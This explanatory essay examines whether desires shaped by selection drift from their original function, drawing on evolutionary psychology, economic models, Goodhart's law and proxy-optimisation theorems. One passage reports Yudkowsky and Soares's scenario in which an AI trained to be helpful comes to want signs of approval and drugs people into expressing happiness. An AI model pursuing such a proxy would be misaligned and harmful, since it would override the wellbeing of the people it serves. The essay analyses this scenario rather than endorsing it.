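# Contraception, sugar and substitutes: whether optimised agents drift away from what their desires were selected for

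## What does the claim say?

The standard evolutionary account is that people like sweet food and sex because ancestors who liked them left more descendants. Modern technology supplies many of the same pleasures without helping people reproduce. Sucralose tastes sweet but contains no energy, and reliable contraception lets a couple have sex for decades without having a child. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, generalise from such cases. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that every time a technology has let people get more of what they like, "humanity has taken the bargain". They expect human desires and reproduction to diverge further as technology improves, and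 they expect an AI's trained goals to diverge from its makers' intentions in much the same way.

### Selection, fitness and proxies

Natural selection occurs because organisms reproduce, offspring inherit their parents' design, and copying sometimes introduces random errors. Most of these errors do harm, but a few make an organism better at producing more organisms like itself, and over generations those variants replace the alternatives. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, compare the process to water running downhill, which is a good comparison because natural selection involves no foresight.

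An inherited trait can spread by helping its bearer have offspring, or by helping the bearer's relatives have offspring, since relatives are more likely than strangers to carry the same trait. Biologists add these two effects together and call the result inclusive genetic fitness, or "fitness" for short. It measures how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of relatives it helps, not how healthy or strong the organism is.

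Hardly any creature wants fitness as such. For most of human history sugar and fat were scarce, a sweet taste usually meant food rich in energy, and people who found enough energy were likelier to survive and have children. A liking for the taste therefore spread, rather than a desire for calories or descendants. The taste is a proxy, meaning something an agent wants that usually went with whatever selection favoured in the conditions where the want arose. Nourishment is its original function, the effect that made the liking spread. With sex, the pleasure is the proxy and reproduction is the original function. As Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), people feel the pleasure whether or not conception is possible.

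A substitute is a technology or object that satisfies a desire without performing the desire's original function. Decoupling is the weakening of the link between a desire and that function. The link can break in more than one place. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call human desires "proxies of proxies", since taste used to predict nourishment and nourishment used to predict fitness. Sucralose breaks the connection between taste and nourishment. Ice cream still provides a lot of energy, but in a rich country extra energy no longer helps anyone have children. Both are cases of decoupling, though only sucralose is a substitute in the strict sense.

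In a note to the supplement's page on why an AI might not pursue its training goal, Yudkowsky and Soares report, half in fun, an online poll they ran on how much people care about fitness itself. It described a shady but credible superbeing who, for one dollar, would arrange for a million children to be born next year, each carrying one of the respondent's chromosomes. Someone who wanted fitness above all would readily accept, but about 49% of more than 1,500 respondents declined, and only 30% said they would accept at a price of $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having 21,739 children, which is a million divided by the 46 human chromosomes. That seems too low, because a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent. The offer is therefore worth about 43,500 children, which makes the refusals even stranger. The poll is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because the respondents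 were not a representative sample, the superbeing's shadiness may have put some of them off, and some of those who accepted may have done so out of altruism.

### Four claims in one

That people want proxies is only the starting point. The position that Yudkowsky and Soares build on it contains four claims, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others:

1. Substitutes decouple desires from their original functions.
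2. People adopt such substitutes whenever technology offers them.
3. The gap between desire and function widens as technology grows.
4. The same thing happens to any agent that an optimising process has shaped, AI systems included.

Hardly anyone would deny that decoupling happens, but how much of it happens is an open question. Someone who drinks a diet cola with a full meal still gets fed, and a couple who use contraception for ten years may then have the two children they always planned. Yudkowsky and Soares say that human proxies have recently become "untethered" from reproductive fitness, which is a strong word for a link that in many lives has only weakened. In the same passage, they respond to the objection that plenty of people do want children, and they grant that many people prize having them.

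The claim about adoption rests on the words "every time", which can be read in two ways. On a weak reading, every technology of this kind has found a great many users. On a strong reading, nearly everybody takes nearly every substitute on offer. The weak reading allows for large minorities who refuse, and for people who take up a substitute and later give it up. A footnote in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* favours the weak reading, since it concedes that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat in spite of their cravings. The claim is also hard to test because it covers technologies that give people more of what they like, so if a product fails, a defender can always reply that people did not really like it. A test would have to establish the liking separately from the sales.

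Even if people did adopt every substitute, the gap could level off once the substitutes had spread as far as they were going to. Other inventions could also narrow it. Fertility treatment, for example, helps people who want children to have them. Yudkowsky and Soares present this part of their view as a forecast, qualified with "likely", and they rely on inventions that don't exist yet, chiefly a treatment that would replace the DNA in children's cells, which they expect parents to welcome.

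The fourth claim is the broadest. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any method of growing a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would probably run into complications of this kind, including methods with no parallel in biology. The human record cannot establish this by itself, however clear it turns out to be, because it covers only one species under one selecting process. A selecting process is anything that shapes an agent by keeping what scores well, such as natural selection, animal breeding or AI training. Most of the evidence for the claim would have to come from other animals and from trained AI systems.

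### What "erode" could mean

The claim that technology erodes the desires evolution gave us, or that those desires drift, could refer to any of three quite different processes. The liking for sweetness can illustrate each of them.

Someone today may enjoy a diet cola as much as a distant ancestor enjoyed honey. The desire for sweetness is as strong as it was then, and only its link to nourishment has weakened. This is decoupling, and it can happen as quickly as a new product can reach the shops.

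Suppose instead that people with a strong sweet tooth consistently had fewer surviving children than their neighbours, and that the difference was partly genetic. Selection would then change the desire itself, making it weaker or rarer, but this would take many generations. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) state in *The Past Explains the Present* that current selection will produce future adaptations and explains nothing about present ones. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) applies the same reasoning to overeating, which became a problem too recently for evolution to have significantly altered anyone's taste buds.

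A person might also lose their taste for sweet things, perhaps after an illness or a few years on an austere diet. The agent then stops caring about the proxy, even though their genes haven't changed and there may not be a substitute involved.

When Yudkowsky and Soares describe desires that become untethered from a target, they mean decoupling, a change in the relation between the desire and something outside it. Their examples work only if the desire stays strong, since nobody who had lost the taste for sweetness would bother with sucralose. Yudkowsky wrote explicitly in the 2007 essay that taste buds have stayed the same while the context in which they work has changed.

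The three processes are easy to confuse in practice. A falling birth rate might mean that people satisfy an unchanged desire for sex without conceiving, which is decoupling. It might also mean that they want children less than their grandparents did. Because the wish for children is itself a proxy, that would be the loss of a proxy rather than decoupling. The third process, selection on the desires, might in the long run close the gap that a substitute had opened between the desires and reproduction.

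Yudkowsky and Soares count love, friendship and the sense of beauty among the brittle proxies for fitness. They also call these things precious and say nobody has a duty to pursue fitness instead, so they don't mean the claim as a criticism of people.

### Where the idea comes from

The premise that organisms do not pursue fitness came out of a dispute among evolutionary researchers. In the 1980s many of them studied human behaviour by asking how it raised people's fitness in their present circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides quote one, Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems within a species might come from a single deep rule such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Tooby and Cosmides thought this approach got the causes wrong, because present conditions cannot have produced the adaptations that people already have. Behaviour today therefore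 promotes fitness only as far as the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to those adaptations.

Two years later, in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that individual organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not fitness-maximisers, a formula that later writers repeat. Their example is a woman called Susan salting her eggs. A researcher who takes people for fitness-maximisers asks how the salt is increasing Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask whether a mechanism makes people like salt and, if so, how it matched the body's need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, the epoch when most human evolution took place.

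The psychologist Steven Pinker popularised the argument in the 1990s with *Against Nature*, an essay in *Discover*. He lists contraception, celibacy, the adoption of unrelated children, pornography, heroin, and people in India who sell their blood to buy cinema tickets. These examples refute the theory that the brain maximises fitness, but they are consistent with the theory that genes built brains which enjoy sex, friends and children, because that enjoyment tended to spread the genes in the environment where those brains evolved. Pinker compares the enjoyment to a lottery ticket whose odds were favourable then.

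This older argument supports the claim that substitutes decouple desires from functions, but leaves the other three claims open. If behaviour promotes fitness only as far as the present resembles the past, then the size of the misfit depends on how the present differs. It doesn't follow that people will accept every substitute or that the misfit must keep growing. Tooby and Cosmides say that inherited mechanisms still frequently produce behaviour that suits the situation, though by no means always.

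Yudkowsky took up the idea in a series of essays in 2007. One from March, which LessWrong's *Superstimuli* page quotes, describes a candy bar as a stronger match for human taste buds than anything in the environment where they evolved. The November essay that borrowed Tooby and Cosmides's phrase for its title adds a comparison with a screwdriver. Its designer meant it to turn screws, but the screwdriver doesn't contain that intention and won't change shape if someone uses it on the wrong kind of screw. Likewise, the history that produced a taste bud is distinct from its structure, and both are distinct from what it leads people to do in a world of cheap chocolate. *Thou Art Godshatter*, from the same year, contains his best-known phrase for the outcome, a single goal that splintered into "a thousand shards of desire".

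Yudkowsky draws on Tooby and Cosmides but disagrees with them about whether a mind could have a goal like "maximize your fitness". They thought such a goal was probably impossible to build into any computational system. He thinks a mind with that goal is possible in principle, and that evolution was too crude a process to produce one. This matters because, if Tooby and Cosmides are right, humans failed to acquire a goal that no mind could have held, and their failure is weaker evidence about goals that a mind can hold, such as kindness.

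Soares returned to the subject in 2022 and distinguished two claims. The first is that humans do not optimise for fitness, which he hoped was uncontroversial. The second is that the future would go badly if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness. He acknowledged that this second claim was more open to dispute and argued for it separately.

The 2025 book applies the whole argument to AI, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells it using sucralose as the example. Training, like natural selection, keeps whatever produces good outward behaviour, and many different inner drives could produce it. An AI trained to be helpful may therefore come to want something that only accompanied helpfulness, such as signs of human approval. Given more power over its surroundings than it had in training, it might get those signs by drugging people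 into expressing happiness, a substitute for helpfulness roughly as sucralose is a substitute for sugar. Critics object that AI training differs from evolution in ways that undermine the inference.

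## Why would selection produce desires for proxies instead of a desire for the goal?

Animals don't want only to spread their genes, partly because fitness is very hard to observe. A creature with that single desire sounds like a strong competitor, since it would eat only when food led to descendants and skip any sex that could not produce a child.

In an example from *Thou Art Godshatter*, an animal eats sugar in autumn and has offspring the following summer. It tastes the sweetness at once, but the payoff in fitness comes most of a year later, mixed up with the effects of everything else the animal did in between, so it would be hard to learn from that payoff to eat sugar. Sex is not much easier to learn from. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and the odds vary with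 the partner's age and health. Our ancestors could not have worked out what raises fitness by reasoning, either. People have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and biologists have only recently worked out much of what raises fitness, such as doing favours for those who return them. Yudkowsky thinks an agent that tried to maximise its fitness without this knowledge would fail badly.

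Economists have modelled these difficulties to explain why people's utility functions include food and sex. A utility function describes what a person wants by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. If selection shaped these functions, one might expect them only to count descendants.

### Too few children to learn from

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, imagines an individual facing a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers and unknown odds. Each pull yields some rate of food consumption, which determines the rate of producing offspring. The odds are new to the individual, so an inherited instruction to pull the left lever wouldn't help. But the relationship between food and offspring stays the same across generations. Robson shows that over a great many pulls, the individual can do as well as possible with a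 simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities, provided the rule scores food by the average number of offspring it produces. He also proves conversely that any rule that does this well whatever the odds must behave as if it contained that scoring function.

The individual might instead count its own children and choose whichever option had produced more of them. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, explains that this fails because nobody has enough children to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a numerical example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual who doesn't know this tries each option once, commits to whichever did better, and tosses a coin if they tie. It ends up with the worse option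 one time in three, whereas an individual born with a preference for A never does. After the trial, the learner averages 1.56 offspring and the individual born preferring A averages 1.67. That difference would double the numbers of those born preferring A relative to the learners in about ten generations.

The inborn preference wins only because A stays better. If A and B swapped places at random from one generation to the next, following the preference would give the right choice half the time, and experimenting would give it two-thirds of the time. By this argument, selection favours inherited desires for things whose value hardly changed over very long periods, like food, while individuals find out for themselves where the food is. Robson and Robalino compare this to a firm whose owner sets the manager's incentives but leaves daily decisions to the manager, who knows more about them.

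Robson also draws a comparison with chess. The program Deep Blue could look only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored positions by the pieces left on the board and a summary of how they were arranged. The goal is to win, and the value of a queen is a proxy for winning that a programmer could estimate from many finished games. A program that could follow every line of play to the end would not need piece values.

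Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson offers no evidence that early humans ever faced repeated gambles of this kind, and says that the idea "strains credulity". That is a fair objection to the bandit model, which Robson gave many repetitions partly to keep the mathematics tractable. But any animal that has few offspring has little evidence from which to learn what produces them, whether or not it faces such gambles. Vromen also allows that Robson's conclusions may be right.

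### Tastes that make up for bad beliefs

Robson's individual, unlike real people, has no beliefs about probabilities. Samuelson and Swinkels give their agent beliefs but make them unreliable. The agent decides once whether to accept or reject an option, such as eating something. It succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it rejects. It gets a noisy signal about each probability and must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, even if one signal is much more trustworthy than the other.

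The whole argument depends on that last restriction. Samuelson and Swinkels defend it by pointing out that a taste evolves far more easily than a piece of knowledge. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the right amount of liking, however complicated the process by which eating carrots leads to healthy children. Someone who had to work out for themselves that they should eat carrots would need inborn knowledge of vitamin A and what it does in the body.

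The agent gets one unit of utility from success and a further $y$ units from the act of accepting. If $\delta$ is its estimate of $p-q$, it accepts whenever $y+\delta>0$. The value of $y$ that produces the most successes satisfies

$$E[\,p-q \mid \delta=-y\,]=0.$$

The agent should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting really are equally good on average, given its signals. If it judges these borderline cases correctly, the best $y$ is zero, and it should want only success. If it tends to underrate eating when the choice seems close, it does better with a positive $y$, which means enjoying food for its own sake.

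In one of their examples, the agent always knows $p$, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The value of $q$ is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best $y$ is 1/3. From these numbers, one can calculate that an agent that cares only about success achieves it 50% of the time. Adding the taste raises this to about 52.5%, while an agent that knew both probabilities would succeed 55.6% of the time. The taste therefore recovers a little under half of the success lost by not knowing $q$.

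Because only borderline cases count, the strength of a taste need not match the value of the action, or even the agent's average mistake about that value. Other things equal, the less informative the agent's beliefs were, the stronger the taste has to be to overrule them. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can put off blinking for only a few seconds, presumably because their ancestors hardly ever had reliable information that they should delay it.

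Fear of snakes works in a similar way. Suppose a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in a thousand and the other 999 notice nothing, while a poisonous mushroom kills two people in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who eat it survive and learn their mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe can cross it hundreds of times without learning anything, and then die. A fear that ignores reassurance is therefore more useful against snakes than against poisonous mushrooms. Similarly, if a desire evolved to overrule beliefs, there is no reason to expect it to switch off when someone reads that a sweetener contains no calories.

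Samuelson and Swinkels explain temptation in the same way. A hunter may know a good deal about whether today's hunt is too dangerous, but much less about whether it is safe to pass up a steak already in front of him, since a famine may come next year. He does best if he feels a stronger push towards a steak in front of him than towards one he would have to hunt. In one numerical example, the ideal push is 3/8 for a present option and 1/8 for an absent one. A single taste for steak can't produce both values, but a taste of 1/8 combined with a penalty of 1/4 for leaving a visible steak uneaten can. On this model, an ancestor in the original environment would also have felt discomfort sitting beside a bowl of cashews, so that discomfort is not by itself evidence that human desires are mismatched to the modern world.

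### Wanting the goal as well

The agent in that model still wants success, and the taste for eating comes on top. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, work out how the two should balance. They distinguish information that stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food supplies energy, from local information, such as how strong today's prey looks. In their simplest example the individual chooses an action $x$, and its fitness falls with the square of the distance between $x$ and some ideal that nobody observes. The evolutionary record points to $s$ as the ideal, and local conditions point to $t$. The best choice is a weighted average of the two, $\lambda s+(1-\lambda)t$, where $\lambda$ is larger the more precise the evolutionary record is. The individual sees only $t$, but it will make exactly this choice if its utility is

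$$\text{fitness}-\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(x-s)^2.$$

The second term is a direct liking for whatever worked for the individual's ancestors. Its weight is the precision of the evolutionary record divided by the precision of the individual's own information, so if the record is three times as precise, the weight is three. If the individual's own information were perfect, the weight would be zero and the individual would want only offspring. If the evolutionary record were perfect, the individual would have no desire for offspring.

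Rayo and Robson illustrate the idea with a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. People can safely rely on an inborn fear of large carnivores because they rarely have a good reason to approach one. But they often have a good reason to cross a river, and what they can see from the bank is a better guide to whether they should cross than an inborn fear would be.

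Outside the extreme case, this formula describes a creature that wants offspring as well as food, as many people do. But the mathematics doesn't require a separate desire for offspring. Fitness in the model depends on the action and the state of the world, so one could rewrite the utility function in those terms without mentioning offspring. These models explain why a creature should desire proxies better than they explain why it should desire nothing else.

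### Satisfaction that resets

A liking for food or status also doesn't explain why getting them so seldom satisfies anyone for long. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker address this in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They assume that happiness has an upper and a lower limit, and that a person can't tell two options apart if the difference in happiness between them is too small. If a fixed scale of happiness had to cover every possible level of success, the differences between the options a person actually faces could be too small to notice. The best design in their model therefore measures success against a benchmark that moves with what the person has had before and what their peers have.

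Robson and Robalino reach a similar conclusion from the noisiness of nerve cells, and connect it with the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of satisfaction to return to its earlier level after a gain. But someone who foresaw that the pleasure would fade might make worse choices between now and later. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that this may be why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. If these models are right, people partly pursue an improvement on what they are used to, and no fixed amount of the proxy will satisfy them permanently.

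### Searching for the best reward

Computer scientists have studied the same question experimentally. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto separated the fitness score an experimenter uses to judge a simulated agent from the reward the agent learns from, although researchers usually treat the two as one. They then searched by computer for the reward that led to the highest fitness.

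In one simulated environment, an agent moves around a small grid containing two boxes, and only eating counts towards its fitness. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of the agent's life. An agent rewarded only for eating has nothing to learn from during that time. If opening boxes is also rewarding, the agent has mastered the skill by the time food appears, and it eats more over its whole life. The search for rewards that maximise fitness therefore favoured rewarding the agent for opening boxes, although an open box adds nothing to fitness. The environment is simple and the timing of the food favours this result, but it shows that a search for fitness can produce a liking for something else without anyone designing that liking in.

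Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis followed this up in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). They gave agents various limits, for example on how far ahead they could plan, and found that rewards that differed from the designer's goal could partly make up for these limits. An agent with no limits would gain nothing from such a reward, because it would already maximise the designer's goal if it were rewarded for that goal directly.

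### Built afresh or left over

Samuelson and Swinkels find that an agent with a full understanding of causes and probabilities does strictly better if it wants only descendants. Rayo and Robson note that one could simply give such an agent fitness as its utility function. The agent wouldn't need to be omniscient, because in Samuelson and Swinkels's model a taste for a proxy is already useless once the agent gets the borderline cases right. So these models give no reason for a selecting process to install proxies if it were building a well-informed mind from scratch.

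Yudkowsky's explanation relies more on the fact that selection never builds from scratch than on optimal design. Animals were learning from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. When early humans began to reason this way, they used the ability to get more of what already felt rewarding. A human engineer might have replaced all those rewards at that point with one explicit goal and a list of facts about what serves it, but natural selection works through small changes and could not rewrite the whole design at once. A creature can therefore keep its proxies after it has outgrown the limits that made them useful.

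The two explanations lead to different readings of the same evidence. Because people enjoy so many things for their own sake, Samuelson and Swinkels infer that people must process information badly in many ways. If Yudkowsky is right, this doesn't follow, because some of those tastes may be left over from ancestors who processed information worse.

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent's desires can change gradually instead of being replaced all at once. As its beliefs improve, its taste for food can weaken in small steps, each of which makes it slightly more successful. But this works only because the agent already wants success. Without that desire, an agent that lost its taste for food would have no reason to eat. The difficult step is acquiring a desire for fitness, a concept that no brain contained for almost all of human history. Whether selection is now weakening any human taste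 is a separate, empirical question.

In Rayo and Robson's model, inborn knowledge or a complete set of inborn instructions would have worked just as well as desires for proxies, so they do not claim that proxies were inevitable. They reject the two alternatives only as unrealistic. They also say that desires for proxies were optimal for hunter-gatherers but may no longer be, and they single out contraception as the change in conditions.

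## How does a new technology separate a desire from its function?

An agent ranks its options by its desires and takes the highest-ranked one. An invention adds an option. If people enjoy it more than the old options but it does less for the desire's original function, they will switch to it and that function will be served less well, although the people themselves have not changed.

How much a desire's function suffers when people choose a substitute depends on what they give up for it. Someone who drinks a diet cola loses nourishment if it replaces milk, but not if it replaces water. A technology can also separate a desire from its function merely by making something easy to get. People may enjoy honey more than any other food and still eat little of it if they have to climb to a bees' nest to get it.

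### Four ways to satisfy a desire

Ice cream combines more sugar and fat than hunter-gatherers could usually find in one food, so it triggers the same liking more strongly than their foods did. Biologists call an exaggerated cue like this a supernormal stimulus.

Sucralose and contraception both preserve a pleasure without its function. Sucralose itself lacks the calories that come with sugar's sweetness, while contraception leaves sex much the same but prevents pregnancy.

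Pornography imitates the object of a desire. A film of a naked person provides some of the cues a real partner would, but no touch or company, so it can satisfy only desires that respond to the cues it copies.

Ice cream, sucralose and pornography work through the senses, and each competes mainly with one kind of natural pleasure. Drugs such as heroin act directly on the brain's reward system. The pleasure they give doesn't depend on finding food, a partner or anything else, so they can compete with every other desire at once.

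Some products belong under more than one of these descriptions. A low-calorie ice cream amplifies the taste and removes much of the energy.

### A worked example

Suppose an hour of gathering and eating fruit gives an agent 1 unit of sweetness and 1 unit of nourishment, while an hour spent on a sweetener gives it 3 units of sweetness and no nourishment. The agent wants 6 units of sweetness in as little time as possible. If there is only fruit, it spends six hours and takes in 6 units of nourishment without wanting any. Once the sweetener exists, it finishes in two hours and gets no nourishment.

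Suppose the agent also wants 4 units of fullness, and fruit supplies 1 unit of fullness an hour while the sweetener supplies none. The agent has to spend four hours on fruit, which also gives it 4 units of sweetness, and it gets the other 2 from the sweetener in forty minutes. Its nourishment is 4. A stronger desire for sweetness wouldn't lower its nourishment, because an agent that wanted 12 units would spend longer on the sweetener but would still need four hours of fruit.

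| Desires | Available | Hours on fruit | Hours on substitutes | Nourishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 sweetness | Fruit | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 sweetness | Fruit, sweetener | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 sweetness, 4 fullness | Fruit, sweetener | 4 | 2/3 | 4 |
| 12 sweetness, 4 fullness | Fruit, sweetener | 4 | 2 2/3 | 4 |
| 6 sweetness, 4 fullness | Fruit, sweetener, filling drink | 0 | 3 1/3 | 0 |

So a second desire limits the loss if the substitute cannot satisfy it, until someone invents a substitute for that desire too. In the last row, a drink supplies 3 units of fullness an hour but no nourishment, and the agent gives up fruit altogether.

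However, the second substitute has to be quite good for the agent to give up fruit. Fruit satisfies both desires at once, so an hour of it replaces twenty minutes on the sweetener plus the time needed to get 1 unit of fullness from the drink. If the drink supplied less than 1.5 units an hour, the substitutes would take more than an hour in total and the agent would go back to fruit. With four desires, and a separate substitute for each that works three times as fast as fruit, an hour of fruit would replace eighty minutes on the substitutes, so the agent would keep eating fruit. This assumes that the agent uses the substitutes one at a time and wants similar amounts of everything, but it suggests one reason why people with access to pornography might still look for partners, who can also offer company and affection.

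A desire serves its function most reliably when the agent wants the function itself. An agent that wanted six units of nourishment for their own sake would eat fruit for six hours and ignore the sweetener.

The calculation is different for ice cream, because it still supplies energy. Suppose a syrup gives 3 units of sweetness and 3 units of energy an hour. An agent that stops at 6 units of sweetness gets 6 units of energy in two hours and has lost nothing. An agent that spends all six hours on the syrup gets 18 units of energy, which may be far more than it can use. An amplified cue harms the agent when it keeps consuming for too long, and stopping will be harder if satisfaction resets, as in Rayo and Becker's model.

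### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone relies on it for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the name covers at least four mechanisms, and uses $M$ for the measure and $G$ for the goal. When applied to a desire, $M$ is how much an agent enjoys an option and $G$ is how well the option performs the desire's function.

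In the regressional type, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the option with the highest score also selects for high noise. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, an option that scores 10 has an expected goal value of 5. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is mild. The sweetest fruit on the tree is probably not the most nourishing, but it is still likely to be more nourishing than a sour one.

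The extremal type arises because very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the relationship between the measure and the goal may differ. The chooser may have learned a rule that was accurate enough over the range observed so far but fails beyond it. Or the relationship may change past some point, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Ice cream is an example of the first case, because the taste for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce.

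Causal Goodhart effects occur when someone intervenes in whatever connects a measure to its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Heroin is a close parallel. Sucralose is similar, because sugar had been the common cause of a sweet taste and of energy, and sucralose provides the taste without sugar. Contraception fits less well because it acts later, between sex and birth, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's causal cases involve changing the measure or something that leads to it.

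In the adversarial type, a second agent has goals of its own. One version is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. Food companies can have a similar effect without any ill will towards their customers. A company that adjusts a recipe until it sells best is searching for whatever people desire most, and it has no reason to preserve the nourishment unless customers want that too. This search makes options with high $M$ and low $G$ much more likely to appear than they would be by chance.

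Manheim and Garrabrant define Goodhart effects as a breakdown between a measure and the goal the optimiser intends. Someone who buys ice cream for its taste has not mistaken taste for nourishment, and natural selection, which produced the liking for that taste, doesn't intend anything. Goodhart's law therefore applies to desires only by analogy. The statistical relationship between taste and nourishment can break down in the same way, even if nobody has made a mistake.

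### Leaving something out

The best-known theorem on the subject, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), concerns a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot that pursues only some of them. The state of the world, $s$, is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is physically possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot maximises a proxy that rises with the attributes it includes and ignores the others.

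The theorem's main condition is that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of states

$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

is compact. In this setting, that means that a big enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. If the condition holds, then for any proxy that omits an attribute and any $u$, however low, optimising the proxy fully will bring utility down to $u$ or below, as long as the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness there is no such guarantee.

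The condition holds if utility and resource use are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute, every attribute always requires at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit of a further unit, relative to the resources it requires, falls towards zero without ever rising as the attribute grows.

Suppose, for example, that the world has two attributes, $a$ and $b$. Let $C=a+b$, so that gaining a unit of one requires giving up a unit of the other, and let utility be $U=-e^{-a}-e^{-b}$. The world starts at $a=b=0$, where utility is −2. A robot that pursues only $a$ moves resources out of $b$. Utility falls to about −3.1 after one unit, −20.1 after three and −148.4 after five, and it has no lower limit. If $b$ cannot fall below −1, the robot has to stop when utility reaches about −3.1. If utility is instead $a+b$, each transfer leaves it at zero, so a robot that wastes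 nothing does no harm however long it runs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises the sum of the first two, one can calculate that each of them ends at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. A community that started near 20 would suffer a substantial but limited loss.

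Fitness also has a minimum, since nobody can eat less than nothing or have fewer than zero children, so people's losses cannot be unlimited. A simpler result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is closer to what might happen to people. They show that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum, as the agent's nourishment did once the sweetener appeared.

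That result depends on the model's assumption that the robot can always gain a little of what it wants by giving up something it ignores. New technology tends to make this assumption true. Before the sweetener existed, the fruit-eating agent could not make such a trade, because sweetness and nourishment came in the same fruit. The sweetener let it save time by giving up nourishment. An invention of this kind changes which combinations are possible, and the agent then gives up whatever it never wanted.

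Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two solutions. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute exactly where it was, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a gain in utility. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy. Small improvements in the proxy also improve utility as long as the robot wastes nothing and the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Repeated revisions can therefore keep raising utility for some time, provided the robot doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Someone who reads about nutrition and starts to care about vitamins makes this kind of revision within a lifetime, whereas natural selection can revise inherited desires only over generations.

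### Wanting everything, in the wrong proportions

The philosopher Sven Neth examines the same model in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a paper on when maximising a proxy does harm. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues summarise his criticism in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026): the model covers only proxies that leave out an attribute, but a proxy might respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what the person values.

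Cross and colleagues analyse proxies that include everything a person values but weigh it differently. If a person values $2a+b$ and an agent values $a+2b$, the agent may sacrifice more of $a$ than the person would like. Their theorem concerns efficient states, where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If the set of possible states is bounded, optimising some proxy that rises with every attribute will lower true value to $\eta$ or below if, and only if, at least one efficient state has a true value that low. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With some weightings, it would serve as many meals as it could and sacrifice satisfaction completely. But it would never choose an inefficient state, and it could reach the worst possible outcome only if its set of options had an unusual shape.

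In the fruit example, a second desire stopped the loss at 4 units of nourishment because the agent required 4 units of fullness. If it had been willing to trade fullness for sweetness at some rate, a good enough sweetener could have led it to give up fullness too.

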